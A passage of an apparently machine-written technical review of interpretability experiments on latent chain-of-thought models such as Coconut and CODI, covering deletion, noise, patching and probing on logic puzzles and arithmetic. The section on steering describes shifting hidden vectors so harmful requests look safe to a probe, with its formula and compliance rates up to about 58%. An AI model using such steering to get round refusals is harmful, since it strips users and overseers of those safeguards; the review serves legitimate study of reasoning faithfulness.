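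Even on MMLU, swapping the latent steps changes 17.9% of LLaMA 3's answers and 23.1% of Falcon's. LLaMA 3's accuracy rises by only 0.1 points because nearly as many answers become wrong as become right. If the models sampled their answers at random, some of these changes would have happened without a swap, but taken at face value they suggest that the steps affect answers without improving accuracy. The evidence that latent steps are unnecessary on PrOntoQA itself comes from the deletion and averaging results, where training and testing use the same task. A swap is more informative when the two problems also differ in a known intermediate value, as in some patching experiments on arithmetic.

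### Steering towards compliance or cheerfulness

Zhang and colleagues ran a more targeted test on the same four models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a hidden vector whether a concept, such as a harmful request, is present. They then changed the hidden vectors just enough to lower the probe's estimated probability to a target P₀. The new vector is e + εv, where e is the original vector, v is a direction of length 1, and ε is the smallest amount that reaches the target.

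For a probe that computes the log-odds of the concept as w·e + b, this smallest change has a simple solution. It runs directly against w, and its length is

|ε| = (w·e + b − log(P₀ / (1 − P₀))) / ‖w‖

Moving at right angles to w would lengthen the change without affecting the probe, so the method leaves those directions alone.

In one experiment, the aim was to make the models comply with harmful requests by making the requests look safe internally. In another, the aim was a cheerful persona. GPT-4o judged how often the response showed the intended change. The table gives these rates in percent when the researchers steered only the written reasoning or only the latent steps. Compliance started at zero in every case, so the table shows the starting rate only for the persona:

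| Model | Compliance, written | Compliance, latent | Persona, written | Persona, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 50.0 | 5.0 | 26.0 → 100.0 | 3.0 → 3.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 57.9 | 0.0 | 31.3 → 46.8 | 22.0 → 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 → 93.8 | 7.5 → 9.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9 | 0.0 | 22.0 → 75.3 | 7.5 → 6.3 |

Steering latent steps has very little effect on refusal or cheerfulness. But neither is an intermediate result in a reasoning problem, and the PrOntoQA training involved neither. A latent step could hold every fact needed for a category puzzle without affecting whether the model refuses a request. The request also stays unaltered in the cache, so the model can attend to it when generating a response.

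The method might favour written reasoning for two further reasons. First, Coconut has only five positions to steer, whereas a written chain has one for every token (about 90 on PrOntoQA in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models). The number of positions seems to matter, since steering all generated tokens works every time, except for compliance in Falcon. Second, the procedure changes a vector only where the probe is reliable and already gives the concept a high probability. If the probe doesn't detect harmfulness in the latent steps, the procedure leaves them unchanged, and a success rate of zero would then mean that the latent steps had barely been altered.

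### Random noise

Cui and colleagues made sure that the disturbance was large. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 100 to each number in the latent vector. The typical length of such noise in d dimensions is about σ√d. For GPT-2, with 768 dimensions, this gives

100 × √768 ≈ 2,770

The latent vectors have an average length of 24.4, so the noise is more than 110 times as long. For Llama, the noise has a length of about 4,525, compared with 44.1 for the latent vectors. The network normalises a vector before each layer uses it, which leaves the original content as less than 1% of the result. What the layers then add at this position is probably also small compared with the noise, so the position can't do the useful computation that a zeroed or averaged one still can.

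For comparison, Cui and colleagues did the same to models with written reasoning, adding the noise to the last token before the answer. These are the accuracies without and with noise:

| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 34.1 | 3.8 | 97.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 43.6 | 8.9 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-2, written chain | 43.6 | 0.1 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
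| Llama, Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Llama, CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Llama, written chain | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

On ProsQA, overwriting the latent steps hardly changes the accuracy of the latent reasoning models, except possibly GPT-2 with Coconut. Another table in the same paper lists that model's accuracy with noise as 97.8%, which would mean no loss. On arithmetic, every model loses a great deal of accuracy, although both Llama models keep about half of theirs or more. Cui and colleagues again interpret the remaining accuracy as a sign of shortcuts, and find less of it in methods that supervise the latent steps more strongly.

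How much this test reveals depends on where the noise is added. Cui and colleagues say they add it after latent reasoning has ended, to the embedding of "the latent token", in the singular. If this means the last latent step, the five earlier steps are unchanged and their keys and values are still in the cache, so the model can use them as well as the question when it answers. A Llama model that still scores 27.5% on arithmetic might be answering directly, but for some problems it might have found the result in an earlier latent step. The noise test can't distinguish between these unless it corrupts every latent position and the model recomputes everything that depends on them.

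The scores of 0.0% and 0.4% for written reasoning suggest that the noise broke the models' ability to write an answer at all, because a model that lost its reasoning and guessed would still get about half of the ProsQA puzzles right. A language model produces each token from the hidden state at the position just before it, and in the written chain, the noise is at the position just before the answer. In Coconut and CODI, an undisturbed marker that ends latent reasoning separates the last latent step from the answer. The gap between near-zero accuracy and 99.4% is therefore partly due to where the noise was added.

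### States outside the range of training

Training adjusts a network only for the states that occur during training. GPT-2's latent vectors have a typical length and tend to lie in certain directions, so the network isn't trained to handle a vector of length 2,770. Such a vector may have an unusual key. If the key attracts so much attention that later positions take in little of the question, the answer changes even if the model never needed the step. If it attracts so little that later positions ignore the vector, the answer stays the same even if the model normally uses the step.

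Aswal and colleagues deleted all the extra positions from the GPT-2 pause-token control, and its ProsQA accuracy barely changed. But when they kept the positions and removed μ_i, the component that the positions of one problem share, the model became unstable. The Llama version also got worse under every change of this kind except one that kept μ_i. Wrong content in these positions can therefore spoil an answer even when the model doesn't need them. So a changed answer is weaker evidence that a step was necessary if the step was overwritten than if it was cleanly deleted.

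The effect also depends on the size of the noise. As a control, Aswal and colleagues added smaller random noise, with a length equal to the distance between the average step at one position and the average of all steps. GPT-2's performance held up on both tasks, including arithmetic. A researcher might conclude from this small noise alone that latent steps never matter, or from the enormous noise alone that arithmetic depends on them almost entirely.

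The replacements differ in how far they take the model from the states it normally produces. A step from another problem in the same task is a state the model could have reached, though not for this question. An average of normal steps may not resemble any of them. A zero vector is even more unusual, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* lists the shift it may cause as a limitation of the study.

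### Directions that affect the answer

Aswal and colleagues also asked whether the influence of a latent step lies in particular directions. For each problem i and latent step t, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the latent vector:

g_(i,t) = ∇L_i, taken with respect to h_(i,t)

The loss L_i is high when the model assigns the correct answer a low probability. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would change if each number in the latent vector changed slightly. Aswal and colleagues stack the gradients from many problems into a matrix and use singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. They keep enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' total strength. These directions form the columns of a matrix B_t and span what the researchers call the gradient subspace.

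Any latent vector then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it. The experiment multiplies the inside part by a number α:

h′ = h + (α − 1) B_t B_tᵀ h

The product B_t B_tᵀ h is the part of h inside the subspace. Setting α to 0 removes this part, setting it to 1 leaves h unchanged, and values above 1 amplify the part, up to 100 times. A control scales an equal number of random directions in the same way to test whether the effect depends on the chosen directions.

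The subspaces are small. For GPT-2 with Coconut, they have about 12 of 768 dimensions on ProsQA and 127 on arithmetic. For CODI, they have about 33 on ProsQA and 36 on arithmetic.

On arithmetic, setting α to 0 lowers every model's performance, while removing the random directions has practically no effect. For Coconut, the size of the change can't explain this difference, because the gradient subspace contains less of the latent vector's length (37% on average) than 127 random directions would (about √(127/768), or 41%). This test shortens the vector and has a matched control, so it is better evidence than the noise experiment that arithmetic depends on something specific in the latent steps. It still doesn't identify what that is, because the gradients measure sensitivity rather than meaning.

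Amplification is less selective. On arithmetic at high α, amplifying the gradient directions changes about as many answers as amplifying the random ones. The direction may not matter much once the vector is many times its normal length.

The results on ProsQA are almost the reverse. Setting α to 0 leaves accuracy intact, as expected for models that can do without the latent steps. But at high α, amplifying the gradient directions changes significantly more answers than amplifying random ones, both in GPT-2 with Coconut and in the pause-token control. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent steps have a graded influence even on ProsQA.

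For Coconut, this result is stronger than it first appears, because amplifying the gradient subspace changes more answers than amplifying random directions, even though it lengthens the latent vector less. Only 2.6% of the vector's length lies in the gradient subspace, so amplifying that part 100 times makes the vector a little under three times as long. Twelve random directions would contain about 12.5% of the length, so the same amplification would make the vector more than 12 times as long. For the pause-token control, the gradient subspace contains 35% of the length and the random one an expected 15%, so amplifying the gradient subspace may change more answers simply because it lengthens the vector more.

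The pattern doesn't hold for GPT-2 with mixed-stage Coconut, which does need its latent steps for some ProsQA puzzles. The gradient directions have no special effect there, and the model's dependence on the steps may be spread over many directions. Results on Llama are broadly similar to those on GPT-2, but few of the pause-token control's answers change until α reaches 100, when the number jumps. Aswal and colleagues suspect that this jump comes from pushing the model into unfamiliar states. They got nearly identical results when they repeated the analysis with gradients for the model's preferred answer instead of the correct one.

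The ProsQA finding is partly circular, because the method selects the directions in which the loss is most sensitive and then finds that strong pushes in those directions change answers. The random control does show that such directions exist and that the answer positions respond to them, so the latent steps are not completely disconnected from the answer. In an ordinary run, though, the same component is small, and removing it changes almost nothing. Amplifying the right component of Coconut's latent steps far enough can change a ProsQA answer, but at their normal strength the steps rarely decide it.

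## Routes from question to answer that bypass the latent steps

A model that gives the same answer without its latent steps must have another way to reach it. Papers tend to call that other way a shortcut, but they use the word for both bypass routes and dataset shortcuts. A bypass route is a path inside the network from question to answer that doesn't run through the latent steps. A dataset shortcut is a surface cue in the data that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning.

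In the puzzle about whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, suppose the model links Rex to dax, dax to wug and wug to blicket while it processes the question. It has bypassed its latent steps, but its reasoning is sound. Now suppose it simply chooses the option that appears in one of the "every" statements. This rule also picks blicket, because none of the statements mentions a gorple, but it requires no chain of reasoning. Adding the statement "Every fep is a gorple" would make this rule fail without affecting the sound reasoning.

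A model could also use its latent steps to apply a dataset shortcut. Deleting those steps would lower its accuracy, even though it never reasoned as intended. Removing or overwriting latent steps can therefore reveal a route that bypasses them, but detecting such a shortcut usually requires changing the data.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call Coconut's behavior on ProsQA a shortcut solution, meaning that the model finds the answer before its latent steps begin and so bypasses them. Cui and colleagues attribute the same behavior to surface cues in the puzzles, which would also make it a dataset shortcut. Cui and colleagues also use "shortcut" for CODI's ability to answer some arithmetic problems directly, which need not involve such cues.

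### Probing for the target

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used entity-level probing to look for step-by-step reasoning. At each reasoning position, they passed the hidden state through the model's output layer, as if the model were about to write a word there, and recorded the probability of each entity in the puzzle. They sorted these entities into four groups: the correct next entity ("wug" in the Rex puzzle, at the step after dax), wrong neighbours ("zug"), the target ("blicket") and all others.

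The share of a group is its part of the total probability given to entities:

share(group) = (sum of p over the entities in the group) / (sum of p over all entities in the puzzle)

In a model that reasons step by step, the correct next entity should have the largest share at first, and the target should have it at the end. GPT-2 with a written chain shows this pattern. In GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, the target dominates from step 0, the earliest reading, and the shares don't shift along the route. The contrast holds for puzzles with three, four and five steps. The Coconut results cover 300 puzzles, but the written-chain results cover only the first 50 of these because probing full written chains takes more compute. The difference between the models is too large for the smaller sample to be a serious concern.

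Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model finds the answer in a single forward pass and then copies it through the latent steps. The deletion results support the first claim, since the model chooses the right option just as often with no latent steps. The evidence for copying is weaker. Every latent position can attend to the question, so each could get the answer from there instead of from the previous step, and the answer would be readable at every position either way.

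Their results on PrOntoQA fit copying less well. The answers there are "True" and "False", so probing for entities reveals little, and the "other" group takes about 80% of the probability throughout. They also compared the two labels directly. Just before the latent steps, the model gives the correct label about 93% of the probability shared between the two. This share falls to about 60% during the latent steps, not far from an even split, and recovers afterwards. If the model were copying the label from step to step in a readable form, the share should stay high. The model may instead retrieve the answer from the question after the latent steps, or carry the answer through those steps in a form that the output layer can't decode.

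The shares also don't show how much probability the entities have in total. If all entities together received 2% and the target 1.5%, the target's share would be 75%, even though the model would be very unlikely to write it at that position. This may well happen in Coconut. When Aswal and colleagues decoded the latent steps of GPT-2 with Coconut on example puzzles, every step gave the marker that introduces the answer, not an entity. The probe is therefore better evidence of which entity the model prefers than of how strongly a latent step represents that entity.

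This preference seems to be related to whether the model needs its latent steps. On the 17 test puzzles that Coconut solves only with those steps, the target's share is only about 25% to 35%, and the "other" group's share is about 70%. This set of puzzles is small, and the researchers selected it by outcome, but it makes the general pattern more convincing, because the early preference for the target is weak where a bypass route from question to answer evidently fails.

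### Models trained from scratch

The small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, behave differently. In two-layer models, the correct next entity has the largest share of the model's belief at intermediate steps, the wrong neighbours keep a substantial share, and the belief moves along the route from step to step. The pattern is similar when the model learns written reasoning before latent reasoning. These models also need their latent steps, since deleting them lowers the accuracy of one two-layer model from 94.5% to 13.8%.

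But this version of Coconut uses a different objective. It trains the model to predict the i-th entity on the route after i latent steps, so the probe finds roughly what the model was trained to predict. The objective could also explain why accuracy falls so far below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. With no latent steps, the model may name an entity near the start of the route, which is neither option.

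Deeper models don't always show the same progression. On three-step puzzles, the target appears early in models with eight and twelve layers, much as it does in fine-tuned GPT-2. Repeated runs in the paper's appendix suggest that greater depth can lead to shortcuts, although the main text states that it doesn't. Averaged over three runs, deletion lowers the two-layer models' scores by 65 points, the eight-layer models' by 15 and the twelve-layer models' by 17, though the twelve-layer runs vary widely. A network with more layers can perform more operations in sequence while processing the question, so it may need extra steps less.

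### Tracing which positions restore the answer

Probing reads a hidden state without changing anything, so it can't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Aswal and colleagues test this with causal tracing, a systematic form of activation patching. It compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model answers the original question.
2. In the corrupted run, it answers a partner question from the same dataset with a different answer.
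3. In the patched run, it answers the partner question again, but the researchers replace the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the one from the clean run.

If the patched run behaves like the clean run, the replaced state carries enough information to restore the original answer. To measure this, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens at each point in the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

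KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the distributions are identical. Let D be the average divergence from the clean run over the tokens of the answer, leaving out any fixed opening such as "The answer is:". Then

recovery = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted

A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restores the clean behavior, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it moves the model further from the clean behavior. For GPT-2 with Coconut on arithmetic, patching all the latent steps together reduces the average divergence from 10.2 in the corrupted run to 3.2, so the recovery is about 1 − 3.2/10.2, or 69%.

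On ProsQA, patching all the question positions restores most of the clean behavior. Applying the formula to the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues list gives recoveries of 88% to 93% for the four GPT-2 models and 75% to 98% for the four Llama models. On GPT-2, patching the latent steps recovers almost nothing, even in mixed-stage Coconut, which needs its latent steps for some puzzles. Aswal and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole test set may hide the effect on those few puzzles.

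For GPT-2 on ProsQA, patching only the most effective question position recovers between 54% and 68%. The model may have gathered its answer at that position by the end of the question. But the position might instead contain the name of the correct option, in which case the patch may do little more than restore that name.

The high recovery from restoring the question doesn't by itself prove that a bypass route exists, because the latent steps come after the question and depend on it. Restoring the question can also restore the latent steps, so information could reach the answer through either route. Restoring the latent steps while the question stays corrupted recovers nothing, which is more informative.

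Zero recovery shows that the latent steps aren't sufficient to produce the whole answer in another puzzle, but they could still contribute to the answer in their own. Suppose the original answer is "Rex is a blicket" and the partner question asks whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. To restore the original answer, the latent steps would have to supply both "Rex" and "blicket", neither of which appears in the partner question. In an ordinary run, the question supplies both words, so the latent steps might only contribute a preference between the two options.

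Aswal and colleagues do find a contribution from the latent positions when they patch components of the network separately. With GPT-2 on ProsQA, the effect is small and clearest when they patch only the attention output. With Llama, it also appears when they patch only the feed-forward output. The models seem to solve these puzzles mostly, but not entirely, through the route that bypasses the latent steps. In some layers of Llama with Coconut, patching full hidden states at latent positions gives negative recovery.

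### Recovery on arithmetic

On arithmetic, both the question and the latent steps can restore part of the clean behavior. These are the approximate recoveries in percent, again from the average divergences:

| Model | All question positions | All latent positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 52 | 69 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 60 | 48 |
| GPT-2, pause-token control | 54 | 43 |
| GPT-2, mixed-stage Coconut | 50 | 64 |
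| Llama, Coconut | 49 | 20 |
| Llama, CODI | 55 | 29 |
| Llama, pause-token control | 64 | 47 |
| Llama, mixed-stage Coconut | 31 | 14 |

In GPT-2 with Coconut, latent steps taken from one problem can largely override the numbers in another. The model's answer moves most of the way back to the first problem's answer, even though the question is different. This is good evidence that the latent steps carry information specific to the problem and that the model uses it when it answers.

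The evidence for CODI is less consistent. Aswal and colleagues write that patching all the latent steps recovers the most in CODI too, but the averages in their appendix are higher for patching the question on both base models. The latent steps clearly have an effect in either case, but it isn't clearly larger than the question's.

The Llama results show why it helps to distinguish necessity from sufficiency. Llama with Coconut loses about 21 points of arithmetic accuracy without its latent steps, so many of its answers depend on them. But patching those steps into another problem recovers only 20% of the clean behavior. The steps may hold an intermediate result, like Walt's 28, that is useless without the numbers in the original question.

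Patching a single latent step recovers less than patching all six together. In GPT-2 with Coconut, patching any one of the first three steps recovers about 40%, but recovery then falls to 7% for the sixth. In CODI, each of the first five steps recovers between 21% and 23%, but the sixth recovers 6%. In the pause-token control, each position recovers between 12% and 15%.

The feedback between latent steps could explain these differences. Restoring an early step also changes the input to the next one, so the correction can spread through all the later steps, but no latent steps follow the sixth. The pause-token control has no such feedback, and its recovery hardly depends on position. However, the last steps of Coconut and CODI may also contain less useful information, and this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

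### What attention weights can and can't show

Attention weights give more direct evidence of where the answer position gets its information. Cui and colleagues examined Coconut's attention weights while it wrote its answers to one ProsQA puzzle and one arithmetic problem. For each answer token, they listed the ten positions with the highest attention scores. They left out the top position, which consistently acts as an attention sink, attracting a large weight whatever the content.

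The ProsQA answer was "gerpus", which the model writes as three tokens. For each token, the ten highest-scoring positions were all in the question. In the arithmetic problem, which asks how much Janet earns from her ducks' eggs (the answer is 18), most of the highest-scoring positions were latent steps. This matches the results of causal tracing on GPT-2, but two examples can't establish how common either pattern is. The ranking also favours the question on ProsQA, because the question has well over a hundred tokens and there are only six latent steps.

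Aswal and colleagues use a broader measure. They take the attention from the position just before the answer begins and average it over all L layers and all H attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer. For an earlier position j, the average weight is

ᾱ_j = (1 / LH) Σ α_(l,h)(j)

where α_(l,h)(j) is the weight that head h in layer l gives to position j. Adding up ᾱ_j over the latent positions gives the total attention they receive, which the researchers compare with the total for the question.

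On ProsQA, GPT-2 with Coconut and GPT-2 with CODI attend little to their latent steps, as the bypass account predicts. The pause-token control does attend to its extra positions, yet deleting them doesn't lower its accuracy. Aswal and colleagues also inserted latent positions into an ordinary GPT-2 and a GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning. Both gave these positions a significant share of attention, though neither had learned to use them.

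Attention can also understate how much a model relies on its latent steps, because even a little attention can carry a number the answer depends on. On arithmetic, all the GPT-2 models attend considerably to their latent positions, whereas Llama with Coconut or CODI attends to them only slightly more than it does on ProsQA. Deleting those positions still lowers each of these two Llama models' arithmetic scores by about 21 points.

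A large attention weight on an uninformative value vector may also have no effect on the answer. Nor can you tell from a vector's position where its information originated. The question's positions may already contain conclusions, and a latent position may contain something copied from the question. So when the answer attends to the question, this could reflect careful reasoning, use of a surface cue, or just retrieval of the two options' names.

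### Routes that skip individual latent steps

A bypass route can also skip only some of the latent steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* builds influence graphs, in which an arrow from one step to another means that the earlier step affects the later one. The graph for written reasoning is close to a chain, because each step mainly influences the next, while the graph for latent reasoning has many skip connections, through which an early step directly influences a much later one. Aswal and colleagues describe the influence found in that study as uneven and non-local.

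Skip connections help explain why setting one latent step to zero changes relatively few arithmetic answers, even though deleting all six is so damaging. In a strict chain from step 1 to step 6, losing the information at step 3 would cut off everything step 1 had contributed. If step 1 also influences steps 4, 5 and 6 directly, its contribution can survive. The network's architecture allows such connections in both latent and written reasoning, but written reasoning may be closer to a chain because each written step has to state a result that the next step can build on.

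This redundancy differs from the bypass on ProsQA because a model that routes information around step 3 may still compute its answer entirely in the other latent steps. A graph of influence between latent steps also can't show how much of the answer comes directly from the question, so the graph could be dense whether the model's overall use of latent reasoning is heavy or light.

### Do the puzzles contain a cheap cue?

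These experiments don't show what the model computes when it bypasses its latent steps. Cui and colleagues propose that ProsQA's simple logical structure and repetitive patterns make surface cues easy to exploit. This is plausible, but high accuracy without latent steps can't confirm it, because a model that reasons properly while processing the question would also score highly.

In Hao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 trained to answer ProsQA questions without reasoning steps scored about 20 points below Coconut. This is evidence against an obvious cue that solves nearly every puzzle, since the directly trained model should have found it too. Coconut's training may still have helped GPT-2 discover a less obvious cue, and some of the directly trained model's 27-point advantage over random guessing could come from a cue.

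It can be hard to tell a shortcut from a full solution, as the ProsQA puzzle that Cui and colleagues print in full shows. The puzzle has 16 statements, and the question is whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. The shortcut from the Rex puzzle fails here because both options appear in the "every" statements. A full solution takes four steps, from Eva to zumpus, jompus, terpus and gerpus.

A model could find the answer more quickly by working backwards from the wrong option. The puzzle states that every storpus is a boompus and that Tom is both. Nothing else leads to either category, so Eva can't reach boompus. Since one of the two options must be right, the answer is gerpus. This method never finds the route from Eva to gerpus, and it relies on the guarantee that exactly one option is correct. But the reasoning is valid, and it would still work if all the categories were renamed. Whether it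 counts as a dataset shortcut depends on whether the task is meant to test finding a route or just choosing the right option. There is no direct evidence that Coconut uses this method.

PrOntoQA gives models even more opportunity to use such methods. Dilgren and Wiegreffe discuss how a model can solve the puzzles without search. A model needs to search only when several rules apply and some lead to dead ends, which is less common in PrOntoQA than in ProsQA. Where only one rule applies at each point, the model can follow it. GPT-2 already scores well over 90% on PrOntoQA without any reasoning steps, so a high score there is weak evidence of search anywhere in the network.

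### Testing for cues by changing the data

Zhang and colleagues looked for dataset shortcuts by adding biased answer options to MMLU and injecting context into HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one text. They conclude that Coconut exploits such cues instead of reasoning faithfully. Cui and colleagues describe the finding more narrowly, as shortcut dependence in certain datasets.

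This approach is better suited than deletion to detecting dataset shortcuts, because it changes the relation between the cue and the correct answer. But a model's reliance on a cue may have nothing to do with latent reasoning. If option C were correct in most training examples, training would push any model towards C, whether it reasoned in words, in vectors or not at all. To attribute this reliance to latent reasoning, one would have to show that a model trained on the same data with another form of reasoning relies on the cue less.

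Showing that a model solves ProsQA through a cue would require ProsQA puzzles in which the suspected cue points to the wrong option, tested with and without latent steps. Evidence that a model follows an artificial cue on MMLU or HotpotQA is not enough. A model that reasons soundly without using its latent steps should do well in both tests. A model that relies on the cue when it answers directly, but uses its latent steps to correct the mistake, should do well only with those steps.

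## What can be read from latent steps, and whether the model uses it

Researchers can often read numbers from the latent steps of a model that does arithmetic, and many of these numbers are the intermediate results a person would write down. The usual method is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. Like entity probing, it puts a hidden vector through the model's output layer, and it then ranks all the tokens in the vocabulary. If "28" ranks first at one latent step in Walt's problem, that step probably represents the running total, but the model's answer may not depend on it. To find out, researchers must change the step and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model were using that number.

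### Swapping one stored value for another

The clearest evidence of real calculation in latent steps comes from a patching experiment on a one-billion-parameter Llama trained with CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later relied on its findings in designing their own method. The experiment used 20 templates for three-step problems, filled with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

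Vocabulary projection shows 8 at the third latent step and 16 at the fifth. The same two steps hold the two intermediate values across the whole set of problems, and the model gives these values a high probability even when its answer is wrong. The final answer doesn't appear in the latent steps. CODI's teacher leaves out the last written step during training, so the model presumably does the last addition when it answers.

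The researchers then replaced one latent step at a time with an average of latent steps from other problems, which had either the same intermediate values or different ones. At the third and fifth steps, the same-value average left accuracy unchanged, while the different-value average lowered it noticeably. At the other steps, neither average affected accuracy. Both replacements are averages of real latent steps, so a general disturbance can't easily explain why only one of them lowered accuracy.

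A stricter version of the test checks whether the model gives the answer predicted from the new value. Suppose the fifth step in the team problem is replaced with an average that represents 20 instead of 16. A model that uses the stored value should now add 8 and 20 and answer 28. The model gave the predicted answer far more often with the patch than without it, and more often than when a random vector replaced the step. Even with the patch, it didn't give that answer very often, perhaps because the question was unchanged and its answer was still 24.

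To test whether the stored values are enough without the question's numbers, the researchers averaged the model's activations on each question over 50 versions with different numbers. This keeps the problem's wording but blurs the quantities, and the model then almost never answers correctly. Restoring the original latent steps raises accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the undisturbed model. Latent steps from other problems with the same intermediate values work equally well, and steps with different values don't help. The two stored values are therefore enough for some answers, but for fewer than half of those the model normally gets right.

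These results complicate the claim that latent steps are replaceable. The fifth step in the team problem can be replaced with a step from any problem whose second result is also 16, and the answer stays the same because the replacement contains the same value. Replacing it with a step that contains 20 can change the answer. If a test swaps steps between randomly chosen problems, an unchanged answer could mean either that the step was unused or that its replacement happened to contain the same value. A replacement test can therefore show that a step is unused only if the replacements are chosen according to the step's content. The first, second and fourth steps passed both averaging tests, but they might still do some general preparation for arithmetic that averaging preserves.

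The templates all require exactly two intermediate results, which makes the results easy to locate. In ordinary word problems, the number of steps varies, and a value may not have a fixed position.

### Searching for known solutions

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions to 1,194 ordinary GSM8K test problems. They took the ten highest-ranked tokens at each position and searched backwards from the answer. In Walt's problem, the search would need to find 13 where the model writes its answer, 28 at an earlier position, and 24 at a position before that. The remaining numbers, 4, 6 and 41, are in the question. The search ignores operators because signs such as "+" rarely appear in the rankings. It accepts any of several valid solutions (usually about five) to a problem.

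One successful example is a problem in which Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudoku puzzles. In GPT-2 with Coconut, 30 ranks first at one latent step, 40 three steps later, and 70 at the last step. The positions in between mostly show markers.

If numbers from the question count as available, the search finds a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from GPT-2 with Coconut, and for 65% to 71% of those from the other three models. If those numbers must also appear in the latent steps, the rates fall to 65% for GPT-2 with Coconut and 8% to 17% for the others. Most of these models seem to store results in the latent steps and look up the given quantities in the question. For wrong answers, the search finds a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions from other problems of the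 same length, and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

The differences between these rates probably overstate how much better the latent steps match the right solution. The search first checks whether the solution's final result is among the top ten tokens at the answer position. When the model answers correctly, the right solution passes automatically. When it answers wrongly, the right result is in the top ten only 47% to 56% of the time, so about half of the searches fail before they reach the latent steps. Among the searches that pass, the success rate must be between 43% and 77%, which is not so far from the rate for correct answers. A solution borrowed from another problem will also usually fail this check, if the check is applied to it. A tougher control would keep the right final result and change only the intermediate ones.

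This also fits the patching experiment, where the intermediate values were readable even when the model answered wrongly. A model can compute the right intermediate results and then combine them incorrectly. Another test problem asks how much money Bailey had at the start if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. GPT-2 with Coconut represents 40 correctly but then adds it to 100 instead of subtracting it, and answers 140. The correct answer, 60, is among the top ten tokens but ranked well below 140.

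Longer solutions are harder to find. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the success rate on correct answers falls from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step problems, and for GPT-2 with CODI it falls from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity to hold long solutions. But some of the failures come from the search method. Vocabulary projection reads single tokens, so it handles decimals, percentages and long numbers badly. The model may also use a valid solution that isn't listed. In a problem about three people's crabs, the listed solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 and then adds 46. The model seems to add all three numbers at once, without computing the 76 that the search looks for.

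### Reconstructing a solution by changing the question

The backward search requires a known solution, which an observer usually won't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, forward chaining, which builds a solution from the latent steps. At each latent step, it treats the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a calculation and lists the sums, differences, products and quotients that could have produced it. The inputs can come from the question, earlier results, or numbers that rank highly at a nearby earlier position.

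Several calculations may give the same number, so the method tests each candidate by changing numbers in the question. In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. CODI on Llama shows 17 at one latent step. This could be 22 − 5, which is Izzy's medal count, or 5 + 22 − 10, which makes no sense in this problem. When Ali's medals change from 22 to 23, the latent step shows 18, which fits both calculations. When Izzy's shortfall changes from 5 to 6, it shows 16, which fits only the first, since the second would give 18. When the 10 in the question changes to 20, the latent step still shows 17, although the second calculation would give 7.

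Each candidate gets three such checks. The method then works back from the answer and assembles the accepted calculations into a full solution. For Ali and Izzy, the solution is 22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390. The last calculation passes only two of its three checks. It fails when Ali has 21 medals, because the model answers 367 instead of 370.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran forward chaining on 460 problems in which all the numbers are different and each is a single token. For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining finds and verifies a solution for 93% of correct answers if every calculation has to pass one check, 84% if two, and 67% if all three. The strictest rate is the most meaningful, because the nonsensical calculation in the medals problem also passed one check. The rates for wrong answers are up to 62 percentage points lower. Coconut's rates are up to 49 points lower on Llama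 than on GPT-2, whereas CODI's are about the same on both.

The checks improve on finding a number in a ranking because they show that the number changes with the question as the proposed equation predicts. But they don't change the latent step while keeping the question fixed, so they can't establish that the answer depends on that step. If Ali's medals go from 22 to 23, the new answer of 410 could come through the latent steps or directly from the changed question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe state this limit for both methods and present the decoded solutions as plausible hypotheses about how the model reached its answer.

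### Readable values that don't affect the answer

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, show how far reading and use can diverge. They trained a very small model with CODI, three layers deep, on a task with no alternative solutions. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and has to update a running value s:

s₁ = x₁, and then s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

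"Mod 50" means taking the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first update gives 55, which becomes 5, and the second gives the answer, 21. The only intermediate result is 5. Liang and Pan call each update a hop, so this is a two-hop problem.

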